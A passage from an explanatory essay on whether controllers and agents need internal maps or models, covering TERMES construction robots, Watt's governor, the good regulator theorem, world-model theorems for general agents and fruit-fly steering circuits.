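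Before construction starts, a program called a compiler converts the user's design into a grid. Each square shows how many bricks should end up there, and arrows between squares show which way robots may travel. Every robot receives a copy of this grid, which Werfel and colleagues call a structpath. A seed brick marks the starting point, and each robot tracks its position from there by counting the squares it crosses.

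Suppose the design is a row of three stacks that are 1, 2 and 1 bricks high, with the seed brick as the first stack. The first robot crosses the seed, finds the second site empty and leaves a brick there. The second robot reaches that site and finds one brick where the design calls for two. The third site is still empty, and a stack of two beside it would leave a drop that no robot could descend, so the robot goes on and leaves its brick at the third site. The third robot finds one brick at both the second and third sites, so it can safely put the last brick on the second stack. Each robot placed its brick using the grid and the heights of the neighbouring stacks, without being told what the others had done.

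Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following the rules will complete any structure for which the compiler finds a valid grid. Their hardware consisted of only three robots and 48 bricks. In one test, a single robot built a three-brick staircase ten times in four hours, and the researchers had to reset it six times.

So the compiler's output contained the building plan, and each robot carried a copy. Deng, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Compiler for Scalable Construction by the TERMES Robot Collective*, call the grid a map. The word fits because the grid's layout doesn't depend on where a robot is, and the robot's count marks its position on the grid, like a red dot on a map. A robot that miscounted by one square would apply the instructions for the wrong site. If the robots receive a different grid, they build a different structure with the same algorithm. In this respect,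 a TERMES robot is more like Ismael's ship than a termite.

The team as a whole, though, has no process that collects the robots' positions or records progress. That information exists only in the bricks, which Deng and colleagues describe as a shared physical database. The compiler supplies the route before building begins but gets no reports afterwards, so it isn't the team's centre of control either.

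Werfel and colleagues also wrote rules for structures that nobody specifies in advance. In one set of rules, a robot that reaches the end of a straight path of bricks may turn left or right with a fixed probability before extending it. The resulting branching network differs from run to run but always leaves the robots room to move. *Multi-Agent Coordination Through Stigmergy for Canal Network Formation on Real Terrain* (2026) also gives its simulated diggers no map of the canals they will produce. Leaving the shape open makes these systems a better parallel to termites, whose rules evolved because the nests they produced were good enough.

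### How the whole affects the parts

A worker that responds to a pillar is responding to the work of many others, so information about the whole reaches it. To explain how this can happen without pooling information, Ismael uses an idea from the physicist Hermann Haken, whose standard example is the laser.

The atoms in a laser's crystal at first emit light independently, in unrelated waves. Each wave stimulates other excited atoms to emit more, and above a certain strength the atoms begin to oscillate in step. Haken calls the resulting common wave an order parameter, meaning a quantity that describes the state of the whole and also governs the parts. The atoms produce the wave and the wave keeps the atoms in step. If *xᵢ* is the state of one atom and *q* is the order parameter, the general form is

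d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *f*(*xᵢ*, *q*)

*q* = *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*)

Each atom is affected by the others through *q* alone. As with the ship and its chart, the influence runs both ways.

Chemical gradients play the same part in living things. When someone cuts a hydra, a small freshwater animal, in half, the upper half grows a new tail and the lower half a new head. The concentrations of certain chemicals vary along the body and switch genes on or off in each cell, so the halves regrow without keeping track of what they are missing. In the slime mould, the chemical cAMP gathers cells, which then form a stalk and a cap. The concentration of cAMP at any point is the sum of what many cells have released.

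Unlike the bearings on the chart, cAMP from different cells mixes into a single concentration, which doesn't show how much came from each cell. The plotter on the Palau could spot a bad bearing because the three lines stayed separate on the paper. A slime-mould cell has no comparable way to detect that a neighbour is releasing too much.

### Could the mound be the colony's map?

Ismael can't rule out the mound as a map just because it is spread over a large area or lies outside the termites' bodies, since she allows maps to be distributed and the ship's chart is outside every sailor's head. She also can't rule it out on the grounds that it carries no information. In her minimal sense, one thing carries information about another if the two vary together, and a mound varies with what its builders have done.

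*Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective* (2026) makes the objection harder to dismiss. It models foraging ants as solving a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of choosing the best course of action over time. Such problems have a value field, which measures how good the prospects are from each location. In this model the pheromone is a transformed version of the value field, so an ant that follows it behaves much as if someone had used a map to work out the best route from every point and marked it on the ground.

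Ismael replies, as in the opening discussion of the slime mould, that nothing in such a field separates the layout from the system's own position or combines the layout with stored information in a new calculation. The mound and the chemical field need to be considered separately.

The intervention test can't be applied to the mound, because it requires changing the map while leaving the surroundings alone, and the mound is the surroundings. When Facchini and colleagues put clay pillars in the dish, the termites built on them, and they weren't mistaken, because the pillars were really there. Unlike a chart, which can show a harbour in the wrong place, a mound can't misrepresent its own shape, so it is hard to see what would make it a representation of that shape.

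If an experimenter drew a pheromone trail to a spot without food, ants that followed it would go to the wrong place even though the food hadn't moved. So a chemical trail can pass the intervention test, and Ismael has to rely on the other half of her reply.

If the hospital replaced its floor plan with arrows at every junction pointing towards the pharmacy, a visitor could get there from any ward without knowing where she was. But to direct her to the lift instead, the hospital would have to repaint every arrow. With the floor plan, she would only have to pick a new destination. A value field, like the arrows, holds the answers for one goal from every position, whereas a map holds the layout, from which a user can work out answers for many goals. Ismael's reply succeeds on this point, and it explains why it is useful to separate layout from position and goal.

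The distinction is less absolute than she suggests, though. Forty sets of arrows in forty colours would serve forty destinations. They would be a wasteful substitute for a floor plan and would fail for a forty-first destination, but a similar system might work just as well as a map for a colony with only a nest and a few feeding sites. A map is worth having when there are many goals or when new ones arise.

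Her appeal to stored information is weaker still. A trail outlasts the ant that laid it, and a mound can outlast its builders. In one version of TERMES, a robot stacks an extra brick to mark a side path as finished, and later robots leave that path alone, so the brick stores information by any ordinary standard. The ants' trail lacks a process that can use the stored information differently when the goal changes.

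Ismael holds that in a self-organizing system the effect of information on the parts is fixed. That may be roughly true of a worker's response to damp clay, but whether the colony's response looks fixed or flexible depends on where we draw the colony's boundary. If the mound is part of the system, each new pellet immediately changes how the system will respond to the next rain. If the mound is part of the environment, the pellet is only a new stimulus. The colony lacks a map on either description, because there is no mark that anyone could move to make the colony act as though it were somewhere else.

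### Simon's ant

The behavioural test for self-governance that Ismael considers and rejects came from an observation about ants. Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, watched ants and concluded that they follow simple rules and that their paths are complicated because the ground is. Ismael generalises this to claim that a self-organizing system's behaviour can't be more complex than the input from its environment, so if the stimulus varies along three dimensions, the response varies along three at most. A self-governing system isn't bound by this limit because its behaviour also depends on internal variables such as goals and beliefs.

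The first half of this must be true in one sense. If the response depends on the present stimulus alone, by a fixed rule *r* = *f*(*s*), then eight possible stimuli can produce at most eight different responses. But what a colony does now also depends on what it has built so far. In two of the trials in which Facchini and colleagues provided neither pillars nor a wall, the termites built their own pillars on a flat, nearly uniform disk.

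Each new pellet is a further stimulus, so a single worker is still only reacting to its surroundings. The claim holds for the colony as a whole only if the colony's own products count as input. By that standard, much of the ship's behaviour would also count as a response to its surroundings, because the crew take in the results of their last order.

Chance is another source of variety. Ismael restricts the claim to deterministic systems, which excludes the TERMES robots that turn at random. But a simple rule can produce variety even without chance. Suppose each lamp in a long row is lit at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is lit now. Starting from one lit lamp, the number lit at successive steps is 1, 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4, 8. Written out one below another, the rows form triangles inside triangles. This pattern looks much more intricate than the single lamp that started it, but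 it is hardly complex at all on a measure based on the shortest description, because one sentence is enough to describe how to produce it.

Ismael concedes that the stimulus is just as hard to measure. We can't count every physical difference, because some differences in the activity of the eye's cones don't affect what a person sees. If every physical difference did count, the position of each grain of sand would be part of the ant's stimulus, and neither an ant's behaviour nor a person's could be more complex than a beach. The natural alternative is to count only the differences available inside the system, but that requires a way to decide what is available without first assuming what kind of system it is. Ismael describes this problem as unsolved.

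Predictability is also an unreliable sign of self-organization. Ismael expects colonies in the same conditions to behave in much the same way once they have settled down. In the wall trials, though, termites sometimes began along the top edge instead of at the ends, and the first deposits then attracted more. Those trials cover only the early stages of building, so they don't refute her. An autopilot that follows a stored route is highly predictable, but it steers by a map. It is better to compare cases where the stimulus is the same and only the goal or the plotted position changes, as in the navigator's table, where the lighthouse bears 090° in every row.

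## A steam-engine governor, and whether good control requires a model

A termite colony works without a map, but nobody gives it a target. Many machines have a target, such as a speed or temperature, and stay close to it as conditions change. Philosophers and control theorists disagree about whether a machine needs a model of those conditions to do this. Ismael's ship, with its chart, would be one example of something very common if all good control required a model, but the chart might matter less than it seems to if good control never required one. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what a model is.

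### How the governor holds a speed

James Watt wanted his steam engines to turn a flywheel at a constant speed, even though the steam pressure and the load kept changing. He borrowed a technique from windmills for his centrifugal governor. Two hinged arms with metal balls at their ends hang from a vertical spindle that turns with the flywheel. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

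Suppose the arms are light, have length *l* and hang from a hinge on the spindle's axis. At a steady speed of ω radians per second, they settle at the angle θ from the vertical for which

cos θ = *g*/(*l*ω²)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are half a metre long, the angle is about 60° at 60 turns a minute, 52° at 54 turns and 66° at 66 turns.

The governor keeps the engine's speed close to its target but not exactly on it. If a mill owner connects another loom, the engine needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open. The linkage holds it further open only while the arms hang lower, which happens only while the engine runs more slowly. The engine therefore settles slightly below its old speed.

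### Does the arm angle represent the speed?

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used Watt's governor to argue that thinking might not involve representations. He compared it with an imaginary computational governor, which would measure the flywheel's speed, check it against the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. That cycle resembles the one aboard Ismael's ship. Watt's governor works without any of these separate steps, and van Gelder proposed it as a better pattern for explaining the mind.

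The arm angle is the obvious candidate for a representation because it rises and falls with the engine's speed, but van Gelder denies that it is one. He accepts that a representation stands in for something else and so lets a system respond appropriately to it. He notes that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. He adds that a correlation between angle and speed would not be enough, and that even this correlation is imperfect because the arms lag whenever the speed changes. His main argument is that angle and speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considers too subtle for the concept of representation.

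Bechtel (1998) gave the main reply in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. On his account, a representation needs a user as well as something to represent. The valve linkage can't respond directly to a rate of rotation, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a position that the linkage can use. Anyone explaining the governor to a newcomer would have to point this out, whether or not they used the word "representation". The lag doesn't stop the arms from being a representation, because a representation can be out of date or wrong.

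Bechtel also denies that mutual influence rules out representation. Ismael's example of a ship supports him, because the ship and its chart also influence each other, but the chart still shows where the ship is.

Bechtel seems to be right that the arm angle stands in for the speed. The governor also passes the intervention test, because lifting the arms by hand closes the valve and slows the engine even if its speed was correct. But Bechtel calls this a very low-level representation, and it is far less than a map. The angle reflects one quantity and does not place it in any layout. The governor also does not hold its target separately, since the target speed depends on the dimensions of the linkage. Changing the target therefore means adjusting the machine, whereas a navigator can choose a new harbour without altering the chart.

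### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem appears to show that every good controller must contain a model. It comes from Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a system in state *S*, a regulator that takes action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. They count regulation as successful when the outcome varies as little as possible, and they measure the variation by its entropy,

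*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes, and *p*(*z*) is the probability of each. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot equally often, and a regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing. The table gives the resulting temperature.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20°C | 15°C | 10°C |
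| Mild | 25°C | 20°C | 15°C |
| Hot | 30°C | 25°C | 20°C |

A regulator that never does anything leaves the room at 15, 20 and 25 degrees equally often, which gives an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A regulator that heats in cold weather, does nothing in mild weather and cools in hot weather keeps the room at 20 degrees, with an entropy of zero.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes acts differently in the same state. Suppose it heats the room on half of the mild days. The temperature is then 20 degrees on five days in six and 25 on the other, with an entropy of about 0.65 bits. Moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always reduces entropy, so the regulator would do better if it never heated the room on mild days. The same reasoning applies whenever a regulator's actions in one state lead to different outcomes, so every action that an optimal regulator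 might take in a given state must produce the same outcome.

An optimal regulator can still choose at random between equally good actions. If the room has two identical heaters, for example, the regulator can pick either one at random on cold days without affecting the temperature. Always using the same heater is simpler and works just as well. Once we remove all such random choices, each state has exactly one action. This gives the theorem that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

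Conant and Ashby describe this function as a model of the system. They conclude that anyone designing such a regulator must build a model, and that a brain must form models of its environment to regulate successfully and efficiently. They use "model" broadly, with examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map that is correct only about connections, and they admit that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions.

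### When a constant action counts as a model

Suppose the owner of the room fits shutters that, when closed, keep it at 20 degrees in any weather. If the shutters stay closed, the temperature has zero entropy. The regulator's action is then a constant function of the weather, so the closed shutters qualify as a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that a deterministic rule for acting is not meaningful evidence of a model.

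John Wentworth, who writes about the theory of agents, makes a similar complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, so a regulator that copied this state to its output would satisfy the definition without modelling anything. In Wentworth's reading, the theorem shows only that an optimal regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the state and then acts on it, and an equivalent regulator could reach the same actions in another way.

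Entropy is also an odd measure of success, because an outcome can be consistent, and so have low entropy, without being desirable. A reader in the Alignment Forum's discussion of the post imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail, so the outcome varies. One that does nothing leaves the streets always full of rubbish, and can therefore count as the better regulator. Another reader replies that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it weakens any argument that uses the theorem to show what a brain needs for survival.

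Alfred Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, says that the original paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it proves what its title claims. The proof shows that useful actions depend on the system's state in a regular way, which is much less than the original paper's title suggests.

### Information kept for an unknown task

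Wentworth's repair changes the problem so that the regulator has to remember something. The regulator receives information, *X*, and keeps a summary of it, *M*. Later it receives further information, *Y*, which determines its task. It must then choose the best action using only *M* and *Y*. Wentworth also requires *M* to contain as little information as possible.

Suppose a caretaker reads the weather instruments each morning and leaves a note for a colleague, who must make some decision about the next day. On Monday the readings imply a 60% chance of cold weather, 30% of mild and 10% of hot. On Tuesday the chances are 60%, 10% and 30%. If the colleague only has to name the most likely weather, the caretaker can write "cold" both times. But suppose someone might also offer the colleague a bet that costs £1 and pays back £5 if the weather is hot. The bet is worth taking only if the chance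 of hot weather is above 20%, so the colleague should refuse it on Monday and accept it on Tuesday, which means the two notes must differ.

The proof generalises from this. If the possible tasks are varied enough, any two different sets of probabilities will call for different decisions on some task, so the regulator needs a different summary for each. If two sets of readings imply the same probabilities, the best decisions never differ, and a regulator with minimal memory gives them the same summary. Each set of probabilities therefore has exactly one summary of its own, so *M* encodes the posterior distribution, which is the probabilities of the system's states given the information received.

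This is a much better reason to call something a model. It also expresses mathematically the earlier comparison between painted arrows and a floor plan, because the variety of possible tasks forces the regulator to keep a full description.

The result assumes that the regulator chooses perfectly and wastes no memory, and few real systems do either. It also does not specify how the regulator encodes the posterior, which could take any form and be spread over any number of parts. In the Alignment Forum discussion, Wentworth calls the work a side-project. He was more interested in when a regulator's model has the same structure as its environment, rather than just giving the same results.

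Wentworth also handles imperfect information about the state, but his regulator maximises expected utility, and he was unsure whether the result would hold for minimising entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the result for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge and minimises entropy.

### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a different result in control engineering in 1976. Roughly, if a controller brings its error to zero despite a lasting disturbance, and still does so when the system's properties change slightly, the controller must contain a process that can generate the same kind of disturbance.

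Let *x* be the difference between a machine's speed and its target, *u* the controller's push and *d* a constant disturbance, such as an extra load. Suppose the error changes according to

*x*′ = −*x* + *u* + *d*

where *x*′ is the rate at which *x* changes. A proportional controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so *u* = −*Kx*. The error stops changing when 0 = −*x* − *Kx* + *d*, which gives *x* = *d*/(1 + *K*). If *d* = 1 and *K* = 9, the remaining error is 0.1. Increasing *K* to 99 reduces it to 0.01, but no finite value of *K* removes it. If the error were zero, the controller would stop pushing and the disturbance would take over again. Watt's governor leaves an error for a similar reason.

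An integral controller also keeps a stored value, *z*, which changes for as long as there is an error:

*u* = −9*x* + *z*

*z*′ = −9*x*

The system can now settle only when *z*′ = 0, which requires *x* = 0. The first equation then requires *z* = −*d*, so the stored value exactly cancels the disturbance, although the controller never measures *d*. The table shows what happens if both the error and the stored value start at zero.

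| Time | Error with proportional control | Error with integral control added | Stored value *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.046 | −0.59 |
| 3 | 0.100 | 0.006 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.99 |

An engineer could cancel this disturbance with a fixed push of −1, but that would fail as soon as the load changed. The integral controller works for any constant disturbance because its store can hold any constant value.

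The controller's internal process must also follow the same rule of change as the disturbance, which is why engineers call it an internal model. If the load increases steadily, so that *d* = *t*, the controller above stays slightly behind and settles at an error of 1/9. It needs a second store to generate a steady increase. If the disturbance rises and falls like a wave, the controller needs a part that can oscillate at the same frequency.

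The stored value passes the intervention test. If someone changes it from −1 to −2 while the load stays the same, the controller pushes as if the load were 2, and the machine drifts from its target until the resulting errors correct the stored value. But this value represents one disturbance, not the layout of anything, and the controller has no record of its own place among other things.

The controller also responds only after an error has occurred. In the example, the error rises to about 0.08 before it starts to fall. Conant and Ashby consider this kind of control primitive compared with responding directly to the cause of a disturbance. They give the example of a cow in a stream of icy air. Its skin detects the cold, so its body produces extra heat before its blood temperature has fallen.

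### Beliefs supplied by an observer

An observer could describe the integral controller as holding beliefs about the load. When *z* is −0.59, the controller "believes" that the load is 0.59, and it revises this belief as errors come in. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects such descriptions to the control theorists' idea of a model. It interprets a system's internal states as beliefs about the outside world, which must change as a reasoner's would. The result requires that the controller can fully observe the system it controls.

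Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) drop that requirement and prove a more general theorem in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They treat an agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states, such as all those in which the room is between 18 and 21 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting state, the pair never leaves the good set. The observer shows this by finding a group of combined states within the good set that the pair can never leave once it is in one of them.

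A simple thermostat switches its heater on when the room cools to 18 degrees and off when it warms to 21. At each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. Once the cycle is running, the heater is on only when the room is at 18, 19 or 20 degrees, and off only when it is at 19, 20 or 21. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at one of the first three temperatures, and "off" as the belief that it is at one of the last three.

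These beliefs change sensibly. If the heater is on, the next temperature must be 19, 20 or 21. A reading of 21 narrows this down to 21, and the heater switches off. The observer now attributes to the regulator the vaguer belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21. The theorem allows this because an agent may forget information but may not rule out a possibility without grounds. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs that change in this way.

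The theorem applies to a doorstop. Its job is to keep a door open, and it has only one state, so an observer can credit it with a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Most systems of interest lie between these extremes. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always begin by building a model.

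They also stress that the model belongs partly to the observer. Their work formalises Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals because that helps us understand it. Another observer could choose a different good set and attribute different beliefs. The choice isn't arbitrary, since an interpretation fits only if the system's behaviour follows real patterns. But this is a weaker claim than Ismael makes about her ship, where an engineer could find the plotted position and change it, while a doorstop contains nothing comparable.

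### Agents that can pursue many goals

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that researchers apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and several other kinds of system. Richens and colleagues define it more precisely as an approximation to the probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), where *s* is the present state, *a* is the agent's action and *s*′ is the next state. They set out to answer the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed that intelligent behaviour doesn't need such a model because the world can serve as its own model.

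They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that its probabilities never change, and that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. The agent always knows which state the environment is in and chooses its actions without randomness. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, *n*.

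For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The proof needs this competence only on a small set of specially designed goals.

### Extracting the model

In the extraction procedure, an investigator offers the agent choices and observes what it does first. Suppose pressing a stiff latch opens a door 70% of the time, and the investigator, who doesn't know this figure, wants to recover it from the agent. She gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways, both of which involve pressing the latch ten times. If the agent turns left first, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it turns right first, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times.

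When *r* is 6, turning left gives a 35% chance of success and turning right gives 65%, so turning right is best. When *r* is 7, turning left gives 62%, so turning left is best. An agent that switches from right to left between 6 and 7 reveals that the latch works between about 65% and 74% of the time. With a hundred presses, the range would narrow to about one percentage point. The investigator needs only the agent's first move for each value of *r*, so nobody has to press the latch.

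An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative when the chances are close. If δ is 0.2, it can do so only when the better alternative has less than about a 56% chance, so it must still switch from right to left between *r* = 6 and *r* = 7. If δ is 0.5, the limit is 67%, and the agent's choices at both 6 and 7 are unreliable. It must still turn right when *r* is 5 and left when *r* is 8, because the better alternative then has about an 85% chance.

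By repeating the procedure for every state and action, the investigator can recover the whole set of probabilities. If *P* is the true probability of a transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the estimate is at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the latch, where *P* = 0.7, this gives the following limits.

| Goal depth *n* | Largest error if δ = 0.2 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
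|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that usually fails must therefore encode accurate information if it keeps some minimum competence over long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the error bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.2 is about 0.005, five times the probability, so the agent may encode almost no information about it.

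Short-sighted agents, whose goals must all be met by the very next state, are another exception and do not need a world model. If one action succeeds 70% of the time and another 40%, such an agent should take the first. It should do the same if the figures are 90% and 10%, so its choice shows which action is better but not how likely either is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can obtain a useful bound on any of the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals of this kind.

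They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the exact assumptions, though the environment was tiny.

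### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments the agent can only partly observe. The extension to random agents requires a failure rate below one half. The latch shows why a limit like this is needed. An agent that tosses a coin to decide whether to turn left or right, and then pursues that alternative as well as possible, succeeds half the time whatever the value of *r*. The best possible chance of success is at most 100%, so the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most one half, yet its choices reveal nothing about the latch.

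Below that limit, the error still shrinks to zero as the goals get longer, but the investigator can only recover a less accurate model than from an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also shows that agents only need to handle goals with two alternatives, which requires less general ability than the original theorem assumed. The error then falls roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than before.

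### From a recovered model to a centre of control

These theorems concern what an outsider can reconstruct from an agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a world model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses the model to plan. The hospital with forty sets of coloured arrows shows how large this difference can be. A surveyor who followed all the arrows could draw an accurate floor plan, but the hospital needn't have a floor plan anywhere. The information is spread over hundreds of walls, and visitors can follow the arrows without anything combining it.

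An agent could in principle work the same way, using a table that lists the right action for every goal and situation. Such a table would be hard to build because, as Cifuentes notes, the number of possible goals of depth *n* grows doubly exponentially (the exponent itself grows exponentially). A compact agent that can handle a large share of these goals probably works out its actions from some shared store of information, as Wentworth's argument about limited memory also suggests. A very versatile agent is therefore likely to have an internal model, but the shared information could be spread across many places and never brought together in one.

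The recovered model also needn't be a self-model. In an example from Cifuentes, an agent moves left or right along a row of five positions, and each move has some chance of failing. The recovered probabilities include the effects of the agent's own actions, but the agent always receives its current position as input, so it never has to locate itself on a map. In a partly observable environment, it may have to infer its position from earlier observations, which is much closer to self-location. Even then, the theorem concerns the layout that someone else can recover, not whether the agent marks its own place on it.

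To find out whether an agent's internal model controls its behaviour, a researcher has to look inside the agent. Neural-network researchers often use a form of the intervention test, altering an internal pattern and checking whether the network acts as if the world had changed to match. Richens and colleagues warn that this method risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond consistently to such changes amounts to assuming that it already has a causal model.

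The warning applies to a researcher who assumes the consistent response, but she can also treat it as an open question. The hospital visitor and the experienced nurse responded differently to the moved red dot, although an observer could have reconstructed the same corridors from either one's usual routes.

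## Fruit flies and rats: maps in the brain that steer movement

Biologists can run the intervention test by changing the activity of chosen neurons and watching where the animal goes. They have made the most progress with the fruit fly *Drosophila*, whose brain is small enough for anatomists to trace its wiring cell by cell. The fly has an internal compass and an internal goal direction, and researchers have found neurons that compare the two. Rats and mice have something much closer to a map of places, but it is less clear how that map guides their movement.

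### A compass made of neurons

The ellipsoid body is a ring-shaped structure near the centre of a fly's brain. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman recorded from the neurons that tile this ring, now called EPG cells, while a fly walked on a floating ball surrounded by a screen. Only one stretch of the ring was strongly active at a time. As the fly turned, this bump of activity travelled round the ring, so its position showed which way the fly was facing. The bump also followed the fly's turns in the dark, although errors built up.

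The usual explanation is a ring attractor, a loop of neurons in which each cell excites its neighbours and cells further apart suppress one another. Activity then gathers in a single bump, which can rest anywhere on the ring. In the dark, the bump still has to move when the fly turns. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, identified cells that could move it. Some respond to clockwise turns and others to counterclockwise ones, and their connections to the ring shift the bump accordingly.

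When a landmark is straight ahead, the bump may sit at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. This difference doesn't matter as long as the rest of each fly's steering circuit uses the same convention as its compass.

### A goal in the same coordinates

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, found a second bump of activity in FC2 cells, which are neurons in a neighbouring structure. They put each fly on a ball in front of a screen, where a bright bar moved as the fly turned, much as the sun would appear to. Flies in this situation often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a constant but seemingly arbitrary angle to the bar.

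While a fly walks straight, its heading and its goal are the same, so a recording can't show which of the two a cell tracks. The researchers separated them by suddenly shifting the bar 90°, which looked to the fly as if it had been turned on the spot. The EPG bump moved by about 90°, whereas the FC2 bump on average stayed where it was, and the fly then turned back to its old course. The analysis included only trials with a clear return (14 for the EPG cells and 17 for the FC2 cells), because on the others the fly might have changed its goal.

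FC2 cells also seem to compete. When the researchers stimulated some of them, activity fell in the rest, most of all in those furthest away. This would help keep a fly from following two courses at once. The fly may store its goal in the strength of the connections onto these cells rather than in the FC2 bump, because the bump sometimes drifted while the fly's longer-term course stayed the same.

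### From two directions to one turn

The heading and goal signals meet in 24 neurons called PFL3 cells. Twelve send their output to the left side of the brain and twelve to the right, and on each side they contact neurons that control turning. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* (2021), a wiring study, had suggested from the cells' anatomy that they might direct turns towards a goal. Mussells Pires and colleagues tested this idea, as did Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024) in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*.

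Let *H* be the fly's heading and *G* its goal, both measured clockwise, and let *e* = *G* − *H*. The right-hand cells receive a copy of the heading that is shifted clockwise by an angle *s*. The left-hand cells receive a copy shifted counterclockwise by the same angle. Each group is most active when its shifted heading points towards the goal. If its activity follows the cosine of the angle between the two, the difference between the groups is

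right − left = cos(*e* − *s*) − cos(*e* + *s*) = 2 sin *s* sin *e*

Since *s* is fixed, the strength of the turn follows the sine of goal minus heading. A positive result means a turn to the right.

| Heading | Goal | Goal − heading | Sine | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 90° | 30° | 0.5 | Right, half strength |
| 0° | 90° | 90° | 1 | Right, full strength |
| 120° | 90° | −30° | −0.5 | Left, half strength |
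| 60° | 330° | −90° | −1 | Left, full strength |

In the first and last rows, the fly faces the same way and sees the same scene but turns in opposite directions because its goal differs.

If a fly can turn at up to 100° a second, it starts turning right at 50° a second in the situation in the first row. After a fifth of a second at that rate, it faces 70°, and the rule then gives a rate of 34° a second. After two more steps of the same length, it faces about 81°. As in the ship's cycle, each correction changes the next reading, and the turns shrink as the fly nears its course.

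The neurons don't calculate cosines of differences directly. Each PFL3 cell adds its heading input, *h*, to its goal input, *g*, and turns the sum into a firing rate. If the rate simply rose in proportion to the sum, the totals on the two sides would always be equal, because the highs and lows of the inputs cancel out across each group. The rate has to follow a curve. Suppose, for illustration, that it is the square of the sum:

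(*h* + *g*)² = *h*² + 2*hg* + *g*²

Across a group of cells with evenly spaced preferred directions, the totals of *h*² and *g*² stay the same whichever way the fly faces. The total of 2*hg* is largest when the shifted heading and the goal coincide, and it falls off as the cosine of the angle between them. Mussells Pires and colleagues measured the real curve, which isn't a square, and their model then closely fitted the cells' average responses. They also found that activity on each side peaked when the fly was about 70° off its course. Westeinde and colleagues use a shift of 67.5° in their model.

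A weakness of the sine rule is that a fly facing directly away from its goal gets no signal to turn. At 175° off course the signal is still less than a tenth of its full strength. Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly when they face the wrong way, and they attribute this to a third group of neurons, the PFL2 cells. These are most active when the fly faces away from its goal, and they send the same signal to both sides of the brain. When the researchers activated them artificially, flies turned in an unpredictable direction and slowed down or stepped backwards. The PFL2 cells seem to amplify whatever difference the PFL3 cells supply. Amplifying it all the time would make a fly overshoot when it was already close to its course.

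### Moving the marks

Shifting the bar changes what the fly sees as well as its compass, so it doesn't isolate the compass's effect on steering. In 2019 Jonathan Green, Gaby Maimon and colleagues briefly rotated the heading signal itself by activating neurons chemically. The flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring the signal back to its original angle.

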